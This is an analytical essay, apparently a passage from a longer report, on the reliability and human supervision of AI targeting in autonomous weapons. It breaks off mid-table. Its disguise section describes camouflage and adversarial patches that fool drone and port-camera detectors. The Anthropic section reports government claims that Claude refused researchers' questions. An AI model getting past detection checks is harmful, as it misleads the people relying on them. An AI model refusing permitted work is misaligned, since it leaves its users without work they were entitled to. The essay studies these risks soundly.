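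Terminal guidance mostly avoids the base-rate problem because the pilot has already picked out the target, such as a truck, and the software only has to follow it for a few hundred metres. High hit rates for guided drones in Ukraine are therefore weak evidence that the same software could find targets on its own.

### Tests on military images

*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) measures how much camouflage harms recognition. The team, mostly from the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They tested it on new photographs, including 303 of vehicles under branches, netting or multi-spectral covers (meant to hide vehicles from infrared sensors as well as the eye).

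The detector's mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it. A detector scores higher by finding each vehicle, naming its type and drawing an accurate box around it, and lower by raising false alarms, so the score isn't the percentage of vehicles found.

Stein and colleagues then used an AI image editor to paint camouflage onto some of the training photographs. This raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss, without lowering the score on uncamouflaged ones. Even drawing black bars across the photographs raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 62.6, so part of the problem was that the detector had never been trained on partly hidden vehicles.

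The painted camouflage helped most when the image editor could already depict that type of camouflage accurately. It did not help with multi-spectral covers until the researchers gave the editor 14 pairs of images based on real examples. An army facing a new kind of cover would have to see it and retrain before the method helped much.

These photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground, and the vehicles were generally easy to see. The detector struggled to tell similar types apart, such as a tank from a self-propelled howitzer. For a commander, that mistake is less serious than mistaking a bus for a tank. But a drone several hundred metres away has a much poorer view than these photographs give.

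Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), from European research institutes and arms companies, tested eight families of free, publicly available detectors in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. They used 80 military videos from France and Norway, with snow, rain and trees in the way. The footage had never been public, so the detectors could not have been trained on it. The detectors only had to mark people and vehicles, not tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

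The best detector scored 29.3 on a lenient version of average precision, which accepts a box that only roughly overlaps the object. No detector reached 10 on a stricter version for objects seen from the air and smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The 13-pixel tank in the earlier example would be one of those objects.

Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised one detector's score on aerial images from 17.5 to 27.1 but lowered its score on ground images from 26.9 to 18.9. All the aerial test videos came from France and all the ground ones from Norway, so both location and camera angle may have affected the results. Larger detectors also did better than smaller ones, but they are harder to fit into a $400 drone.

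The scores probably understate how useful the detectors would be. Some detectors scored lower because their box around a tank left out the gun barrel, which wouldn't matter to a commander. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on military images is still essential. An army with thousands of hours of its own combat footage to train on should get considerably better results than these.

An average can also hide a bad failure. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, another TNO team (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) ran a general image classifier with no military training on 289 images of vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It named the type of vehicle correctly 81% of the time in one video and 88% in another, but only 45% in the third. The team attributes the variation to video quality. A tester with only the two higher-scoring videos would have expected about 85% on other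 videos too.

Testers can't remove this risk by collecting more images, because the number of possible scenes is practically unlimited. They can look for patterns in the failures, such as smoke or a particular kind of background, but a person usually has to go through the errors by hand. Alblas and colleagues tried to automate this search with AI that groups similar images and describes what they share. On military images, the descriptions overlapped too much for the method to replace human inspectors.

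### Disguise and deliberate deception

Enemies adapt to recognition software. Kott and Stump warned in 2019 that attackers could fool image-recognition programs in the real world without knowing how they work inside, and that defenders would find such tricks very hard to spot from one source of data. *VFACamou* (2026) describes camouflage patterns that hide people from drones and still look natural to the human eye. The patterns reduced detection rates in experiments with eight detectors.

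Simple disguises may be more dangerous than printed patches designed to confuse cameras. Houthi forces in Yemen have attacked ships with explosive boats that look like local fishing boats, some with dummies on board. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, compared this kind of disguise with patches used against a port's cameras. The patches hid an attacking boat in up to 29% of attempts, but none of the 420 configurations made the software label the boat as harmless. A boat that shows up on radar but not on camera is suspicious, while one that looks like a fishing boat to both the software and the sentry raises no alarm.

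Reifschneider addresses this by comparing how a boat looks with how it moves. A camera identifies the type of boat, radar tracks its movement, and a computer raises an alarm if boats of that type rarely move that way. Recordings of real attacks are scarce, so he took recorded tracks of harmless boats and replaced the last part of each with a simulated attack. When a supposed pleasure boat headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots, a check on how fast it was approaching the port caught 94% to 95% of attacks, compared with 12% for a check on speed alone.

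An attacker can stay below both limits, but at the closing-speed limit the last 6 nautical miles take at least 31 minutes. An attacker can also pretend to be passing by and turn late, which may leave the defenders about a minute to respond.

Together, the two checks also raised false alarms, flagging 4.9% of harmless traffic overall and 12.3% of recreational boats. At a port where 1,000 pleasure boats approach for every attacker, that is 123 false alarms per attack. That rate might be tolerable if the response to an alarm is to send a patrol boat to look, but it plainly isn't if the response is to open fire. The results come entirely from simulation, with ships' transponder data used in place of radar.

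### Tanks and people

A tank looks the same whatever its crew intends, but whether soldiers may attack a person depends on what that person is doing, which can change in a second. A soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, but still wears the same uniform. A civilian farmer may carry a rifle to guard his animals. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants as particularly difficult for weapons that use explosive or kinetic force, especially in towns.

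Software is already fairly good at finding people. In tests by Liezenga and colleagues, detectors scored above 60 on the strict measure only for people who filled a large part of the image. But detecting a person doesn't establish what that person is doing. At 300 metres, where each pixel covers half a metre, a raised arm is about one pixel long.

With a better camera, a program could learn to recognise raised hands, but it would still have to distinguish surrendering from waving to a friend or climbing out of a trench. Engineers have thousands of photographs of tanks to train on and far fewer recordings of surrenders, which also vary more. Some fighters would fake whatever gesture the software accepted, and making the software stricter to exclude them would risk shooting more people who were really surrendering.

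These errors are worse when targets are rare. If the crowded town in the table held 10,000 people instead of objects, 20 of them fighters, the same detector would flag about 200 civilians as targets. An error rate near 2% would be unacceptable there unless a person checked the results.

### Kott's judgement after eight years

Kott wrote in 2018 that operating intelligently on the battlefield he foresaw was "far beyond the current state of AI". Devices would have to learn from a handful of examples, most of them unlabelled and some planted by the enemy, using small processors with little electric power. Kott and Stump contrasted these conditions with ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, each with one main subject, that was behind much of the progress in image recognition.

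Several of those obstacles have since shrunk. Stein and colleagues needed only 24 photographs of each vehicle type to reach 86.6, because their detector had already been trained on enormous collections of ordinary images. The classifier that Alblas and colleagues used had not been trained on military data. Computing power has also become cheap. Guidance modules that follow a moving truck cost $50 to $100, and the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia carried a consumer minicomputer.

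Flying without a pilot is no longer unusual. The drones that passed Ukraine's September 2026 trial did it, as did the eight British quadcopters.

Kott's concern about deception has held up much better. He wanted devices to learn during the battle, as both sides changed their tactics. Stein and colleagues improved their detector by retraining it beforehand on known camouflage, and Reifschneider's checks depend on years of records of how harmless boats behave. Machines in 2026 can readily recognise a familiar vehicle in familiar surroundings, but these tests were not designed to measure whether they can adapt within hours to an entirely new disguise.

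### The GAO's review of ten projects

Armed forces that test and monitor their own systems may know more about them than outside researchers do. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's safeguards in its 14 October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*. The report counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department as of February 2026. One is Maven, which detects and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity.

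*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story carried by KJZZ, summarises a GAO survey of ten parts of the Defense Department about one project each, including automatic target recognition. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using their project operationally. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six tenets of responsible AI, which cover areas including oversight and verification. Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

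Ten selected projects out of 378 can't show how common these problems are. The survey also didn't measure how often any system picks the wrong target. The six teams that identified risks may have been more careful than the others, since every system of this kind has risks.

The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying. If accuracy can drop from 88% to 45% between two videos from the same war, a successful test before deployment doesn't show how accurate the system will be in its third month at the front.

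The Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council for sharing solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations on staffing and on a charter for the council, but had not carried them out by 22 October. Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

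### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Drones carry vision programs that do little except mark and follow objects. The year's best-known dispute about reliability concerned large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, which are general-purpose systems that work mainly with text and usually run in data centres. These models can misread an instruction, invent a fact or refuse a request, so researchers test them differently. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, compares language models' choices of targets with the laws of war and with US military practice on acceptable civilian harm.

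The Pentagon uses Anthropic's models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic reportedly asked how the department was using Claude, and officials began to worry that the company would restrict their use of it. The Pentagon asked AI companies to allow "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

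On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then had Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon keep the company's products out of defence contracts. As of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

The Pentagon also argued that Claude might be unreliable. It feared that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people would die as a result. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms of use. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim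 that the company could manipulate the model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Anthropic and the Pentagon could both be right about the same model, since it might attack the wrong thing one day and refuse a lawful order the next. They disagree about who should decide whether a model is good enough. Anthropic knows its model's weaknesses best, while the Pentagon knows the mission and is responsible for the result. The Pentagon also has its own approval process for autonomous weapons, so permission for all lawful uses would not by itself put Claude in a missile. The Pentagon's case depends on its testing being thorough, and the GAO's findings are a reason to doubt that it is. Amodei was also describing the models of February 2026, so his objection could stop applying as newer models improve.

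The courts have not settled the technical question. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation of Anthropic was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation 2–1. It found Hegseth's concern reasonable under a broader law that does not require hostile intent, and did not examine how well Claude would choose targets. The California ruling still blocks the first designation, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), but the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic under the second.

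Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

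### Do machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that machines shouldn't have to be perfect, because people make terrible mistakes too, as the crew of the Vincennes did when they shot down an airliner. A machine isn't frightened, angry or exhausted. It can also wait for the other side to shoot first, since losing a drone is far less serious than losing a soldier.

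People are poor at watching screens for hours. Reifschneider cites a simulated security-camera exercise in which two-thirds of the operators missed a conspicuous event in the area they were paying attention to, and experienced staff did no better than novices. This is good evidence for having software watch the screens and alert a person, but it is of little use in deciding whether software would judge better than a person who is already looking at the suspect.

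Soldiers' fear is also a weaker argument for machine autonomy with drones than with infantry. A pilot several kilometres away is not in immediate danger if the man on the screen turns out to be armed, although drone crews in Ukraine have good reason to fear enemy drones. Operating from a distance removes some of the pressure on the soldier while leaving the decision to a human.

A machine with a lower error rate than a soldier may still make more errors, because it makes many more decisions. Suppose a tired soldier misjudges 5% of the civilians he meets, and a drone's software misjudges 2%. A soldier who meets 40 civilians on patrol misjudges two, while a drone that scans 1,000 civilians misjudges 20. If each misjudgement can lead to a shot, the drone can do more harm despite being more accurate.

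Machines that run the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. One nervous soldier may fire at a school bus that another soldier would recognise, but if 500 drones share software that mistakes the bus for a missile truck, all 500 will make that mistake. An enemy who discovers the weakness can exploit it repeatedly, although engineers can correct all 500 drones with one update once somebody notices the error.

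Machines may well outperform people at narrow tasks. A radar system that fires at incoming grenades reacts faster than any crew, and a program trained on artillery pieces could plausibly identify them better than an exhausted conscript with binoculars. To test this, researchers would have to show soldiers and software the same recordings under the same time limits, include a realistic share of civilians, and count both missed threats and wrongly chosen targets. They should also test soldiers working with the software, since armies could use both together. Stein and colleagues and Liezenga and colleagues compared programs only with other programs.

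## What a human supervisor can do at machine speed

To stop a mistaken attack that a machine has proposed or begun, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand the situation, decide that the attack should not go ahead, act on that decision, and do all this in time for the action to take effect. Suppose the supervisor has a 90% chance of completing each step after completing the one before. The chance of stopping the attack is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If any step is impossible, for instance because the missile has already hit, the supervisor cannot stop the attack, however skilled they are at the others.

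If the supervisor is absent, an attack that needs approval cannot go ahead, but one that the supervisor can only veto will. A supervisor who approves every request out of habit stops no attacks under either arrangement.

### How many targets one person can review

Suppose an AI system proposes 30 targets an hour and a proper check takes four minutes. Each hour then brings 120 minutes of checking, which would keep two reviewers busy without pause. A single reviewer would have to cut each check to two minutes.

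Even two reviewers are too few in practice, because targets arrive unevenly and some take longer to check than others. Reviewers with no spare time never clear the queue that builds up after a busy spell. The waits below come from the standard queueing formula, which assumes that targets arrive at random and that review times vary widely:

| Reviewers | Share of their time spent reviewing | Average wait before a review starts |
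| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 3 | 67% | 1.8 minutes |
| 4 | 50% | 21 seconds |

Keeping three seats filled around the clock takes at least nine people on eight-hour shifts.

Software can increase the number of proposed targets much faster than an army can train people to review them. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research finding that 20 people in a US Army corps, using the Pentagon's Maven targeting software, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. This reduction in staff is harmless if the software replaced only clerical work, but not if some of those 2,000 people also caught mistakes.

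A reviewer who has to halve the time spent on each target must skip some checks, such as looking at a recent photograph or asking a colleague about an odd detail. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a similar risk for a fighter pilot who supervises drones. If a drone's AI rapidly produces a list of targets, the pilot may overlook the one civilian aircraft on it. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but crews under pressure have failed to recognize an airliner or a friendly jet.

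### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The operator of the Patriot air defence system is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, explains in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where the air is more crowded and objects are easier to misidentify. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode, but it came to rely on that mode after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

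Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reports that Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and that the display showed it heading straight for the Patriot crew. The Patriot crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

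The board of inquiry found a long list of contributing causes. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air.

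The crew had about a minute to decide, roughly as long as the ship's officer had when facing the slower anti-ship missile. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. The crew's query added little, because the computer had already counted the lack of a reply as a sign of a hostile missile. A better connection to headquarters would have given them independent evidence.

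After this accident, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby. A launcher could not fire until someone returned it to ready, which was supposed to allow a second look. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. He did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode and would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor fired at the false missile hit a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

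Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, so a veto may still work after launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor. Hawley thought this unfair, because the officer would have had to realise, while the interceptor was in the air, both that it had launched and that its target was false.

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. The system engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and destroyed at least eight. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or only one for every 20,500 flights. But because enemy missiles were so rare, those two made up 18% of its 11 engagements, by Hawley's count.

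The Board criticised the electronic identification system and the weak connections between Patriot and other air defences. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

Hawley is less confident that more control would help. He thinks people are very bad at watching an automatic system for hours and then taking over at the right moment. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks a supervised system with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic.

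### Iran Air Flight 655

The Patriot crew trusted a wrong classification, while the crew of the USS Vincennes misread accurate data. The ship's Aegis system supplied the aircraft's altitude, speed and transponder signals, and the crew had to work out what they meant. The Navy's inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), does not support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. In a note endorsing the inquiry's findings, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff pointed out that identifying the type of aircraft was still a matter for human judgement.

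On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The airliner was 27 minutes behind schedule and flew towards the ship. About three minutes after take-off, an operator picked up a transponder code that US intelligence associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had left the equipment set to query the area around the airport, and unusual atmospheric conditions may have carried a signal to the ship from another aircraft there. One officer suggested that the approaching aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

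The captain planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but held back because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. In the last half-minute or so before the captain decided to fire, a crew member began reporting that it was descending towards the ship. It was climbing, as the crew member's own screen would have shown. The officer advising the captain on air defence also had the correct altitude on his screen, but he passed on the report without checking. The captain fired two missiles, which hit the airliner at 13,500 feet with about 290 people on board.

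The inquiry brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the false reports. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects information that doesn't fit. *The Vicennes incident* examines another possibility, that two aircraft's computer-assigned track numbers were swapped and somebody may therefore have read out the wrong aircraft's altitude.

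The captain learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired, but he spent most of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. The general who reviewed the inquiry put his real decision time at under a minute. A time budget based only on distance and speed would overestimate an officer's decision time because it leaves out his other tasks.

The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. The chairman recommended adding an indication of whether a contact was ascending or descending. This would make a mistake easier to notice and still leave the decision to the captain. The inquiry considered the captain's choice reasonable given what his crew had told him.

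### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on both in a military setting, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

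Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. They were 3.4 percentage points more likely to do so in the harder rounds, which combined time pressure with a worse view of the aircraft, and 1.7 points more likely when the AI was described as thoroughly tested. Each practice round a participant had got right lowered the rate by about one point. People who knew a little about AI followed its advice more than those who knew nothing, but the effect reversed among people who knew a lot.

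In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right; when it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

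The cadets were also more skilled, identifying 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. Somebody who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The groups still differed in how readily they took advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

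Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials analysed, 516 for the cadets, is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they would have received AI advice. The 45% therefore seems to include trials in which participants already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change their answer.

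The cadets took their adviser's reliability into account, which is the most useful result for commanders. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when testing was described as still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Telling operators how well a system has performed in tests takes little effort, but the cadets were students completing a 12-minute survey, and tired officers who fear a missile attack may respond differently.

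*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which a robot gave participants random advice about whether someone was an enemy. The advice lowered their accuracy by about 20%. They were less willing to reverse a judgement that someone was a civilian ally than a judgement that someone was an enemy, so bad advice may be less likely to persuade them to kill an ally than to spare an enemy.

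Real targeting software should be right far more often than random advice, but that may make its users less careful. An operator who has seen 500 correct recommendations has little reason to suspect the next one. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### Approving every strike in Gaza and Iran

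Armies also use AI to choose targets that don't have to be struck by a deadline, and people formally approve every strike. In Gaza, Israeli forces have used the Gospel and Lavender systems to recommend targets and search databases of suspected fighters. Early press reports said operators had only seconds to decide on each of Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation, think those reports were probably wrong. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept.

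The software's confidence setting can matter more than the time reviewers spend on each name. Suppose the software lists 1,000 people at a setting where 90% are fighters. If reviewers catch half of the 100 errors, 50 remain. At a stricter setting where 98% are fighters, a list of 1,000 would contain only 20 errors before review, although finding that many names would take longer. The two explanations for what happened in Gaza are also compatible, because a looser setting produces a longer list, which leaves reviewers less time for each person.

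On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but officials involved in it anonymously described the findings to Bloomberg, whose account the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

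The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed walls separating the two by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings on the ground in 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* (2026), the military reviewed the building again in later years without updating that database. The site was therefore entered into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

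Maven combines more than 150 sources of data. Before the attack, staff used it to do much of the work on target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some of them expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though investigators could not say why. Researchers call this kind of mistake an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no warning. The West Point experiment did not test for it. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

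US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Spending four minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 67 hours, or less than seven hours each for ten people. US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had ten members before Hegseth's cuts reduced it to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the school, partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning.

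The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which was a reason to launch the strikes close together but not to check the targets quickly. The building had been in the same place for years, and no time limit prevented somebody from looking at it again.

More time would not have helped a reviewer who spent it reading the same outdated record. The reviewer needed a recent photograph or the analyst's note from 2019. The officials did not know whether a civilian-harm review would have flagged the problem, although such reviews include mapping the civilian surroundings. UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime.

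### More reviewers, better training and fewer alerts

Hiring more reviewers is the simplest remedy when there is no deadline for engaging the target. It helps much less against a single supersonic missile, because ten officers with ten seconds to decide have no more time than one would. In a raid of several missiles, the officers can divide the targets among themselves, as long as they don't all fire at the same one.

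Training can help a crew use a short time better. After 2003, the Army added exercises based on the Patriot accidents and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses had not become much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts. Crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events departed from the script. He recommended hands-on practice with difficult cases. Commanders could also slip known false targets into exercises and measure how many the reviewers catch.

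Another option is to send reviewers only the doubtful cases. If the software refers 6 of its 30 targets an hour, one reviewer can spend up to ten minutes on each. This fails when the software misses a doubtful case. The Tornado met all of Patriot's criteria for a hostile missile, and the school at Minab apparently prompted no warning. If 5 of every 100 proposed targets are wrong and the software refers 3 of those, no reviewer sees the other 2.

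Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. The check is valuable, but it could make matters worse if staff treat the absence of a warning as clearance. To guard against this, a reviewer could also check a random tenth of the targets that the software did not refer for review. At 24 such targets an hour and four minutes per check, this would take about ten minutes of each hour.

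### Holding fire by default

A weapon can also hold fire until a person releases it. The standby order after the Tornado accident was meant to ensure this, but it failed because the command to get ready was also, in effect, the command to fire. A better design would have separate commands for readying and firing, show the officer what the next command will do, and keep the weapon from firing automatically when it comes off standby.

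Even a well-designed hold on firing can get people killed if the threat is fast. After the F-18 accident, Patriot units could fire only with specific authorisation from the Air Force, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this was impractical, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly, and that the order had effectively taken Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. Holding fire by default therefore makes most sense when failing to fire at a real target would do less harm than hitting the wrong thing, as with a truck that a drone can keep following.

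### Deciding before the attack

Hold-fire designs and alerts for doubtful cases leave the human decision at the moment of the attack. Pre-authorisation moves it earlier, when an officer may have hours to consult lawyers, study flight schedules and define the permitted targets. People also decide in advance when they set a confidence level or write the criteria for classifying a missile. Whoever wrote Patriot's criteria had a large part in the decision to fire on the Tornado, without knowing it would be there. Criteria designed around the weapons Iraq had could have protected the aircraft without delaying the crew.

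An earlier decision cannot take account of what happens afterwards. Suppose an officer approves attacks on military trucks along a road after checking that no civilians are nearby. If civilians arrive at random, once every *T* minutes on average, the chance that at least one arrives during an approval lasting *t* minutes is:

*chance = 1 − e^(−t/T)*

| Average gap between civilian arrivals | Approval lasts 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
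| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day | 1% | 4% | 22% |
| Two hours | 8% | 39% | 95% |
| Five minutes | 86% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

An approval that is reasonable for an hour on an empty track is therefore out of date almost immediately on a busy street. A civilian's arrival removes the basis on which the officer approved the attacks, even though the civilian may pass well away from any target. The situation can also change because a crew surrenders or friendly troops capture the trucks.

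The officer can limit this loss by approving a smaller area or a shorter period, and by keeping a link to the weapon so they can cancel the approval. A jammed weapon cannot receive a cancellation, so if a weapon may lose contact, its approval has to be short enough to remain valid without contact. If the weapon cannot reach its target before the approval expires, it should not attack.

Expiry dates would also help with fixed targets, whose records can stay in a database for years. If each site had been taken off the target list until somebody confirmed its use with a recent image, planners would have had to look again at the compound in Minab, where the play markings had been visible since at least 2018.

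## What happens when both sides automate

Short-lived approvals, second checks and weapons that hold fire by default all slow a force somewhat. A commander may accept the delay against an enemy whose officers also need time to decide. Supporters of greater autonomy argue that the delay becomes intolerable once the enemy stops waiting for its officers.

### The argument from competition

Suppose two armies are fighting an artillery duel. Radar needs 30 seconds to trace a shell back to the gun that fired it, return fire takes 45 seconds to land, and gun crews drive away three minutes after their first shot. Each army then has 1 minute 45 seconds to approve its return fire. If one army's officers take two minutes, its shells always land after the enemy guns have left. If the other army's computers decide at once, it can hit every enemy gun before the crew drives away, and the slower army soon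 has no artillery left, however good its officers' judgement is.

The opinion article in The Cipher Brief calls human review both a safeguard and a "structural disadvantage" for this reason. It adds that reviewers who rubber-stamp the machine's proposals slow the force down without catching mistakes.

Some writers expect this to happen across whole wars. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (2017) defines "hyperwar" as conflict with almost no human decisions in the OODA loop. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, Chinese scholars call a similar idea the battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat outpaces human control. CNAS warns that competition could make it seem necessary to hand control to machines, even though people might then be unable to manage escalation or end the war.

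The US Army War College's War Room (2026) describes a version in which a commander sets a confidence threshold in advance and the system acts as soon as a forecast of the enemy's next move crosses it. The advantage then depends on how accurate the forecasts are. As the farmland example showed, a machine can give high confidence scores and still be wrong most of the time.

In a January 2026 memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race and "therefore speed wins". He was writing mainly about how quickly the Pentagon adopts AI. A force can install new software every week and still have an officer approve each strike. But he also said that the department now treats obstacles in testing as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Less testing would probably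 mean more mistakes, which affect whether automation is worthwhile.

### The choice as a game

Suppose two forces, Red and Blue, each choose whether to keep human approval or automate. If both keep it, each scores 0. Four quantities determine the other scores:

- *g*, what a side gains by being faster than its enemy
- *l*, what a side loses by being slower
- *m*, the cost of the extra mistakes a side makes when it automates
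- *r*, the cost to each side of the extra risk of unwanted escalation when both automate

Automating against an enemy that keeps approval pays if *g > m*. Automating against an enemy that has automated pays if *l > m + r*. With *g* = 3, *l* = 4, *m* = 1 and *r* = 2, the scores are as follows, with Blue's first:

| | Red keeps approval | Red automates |
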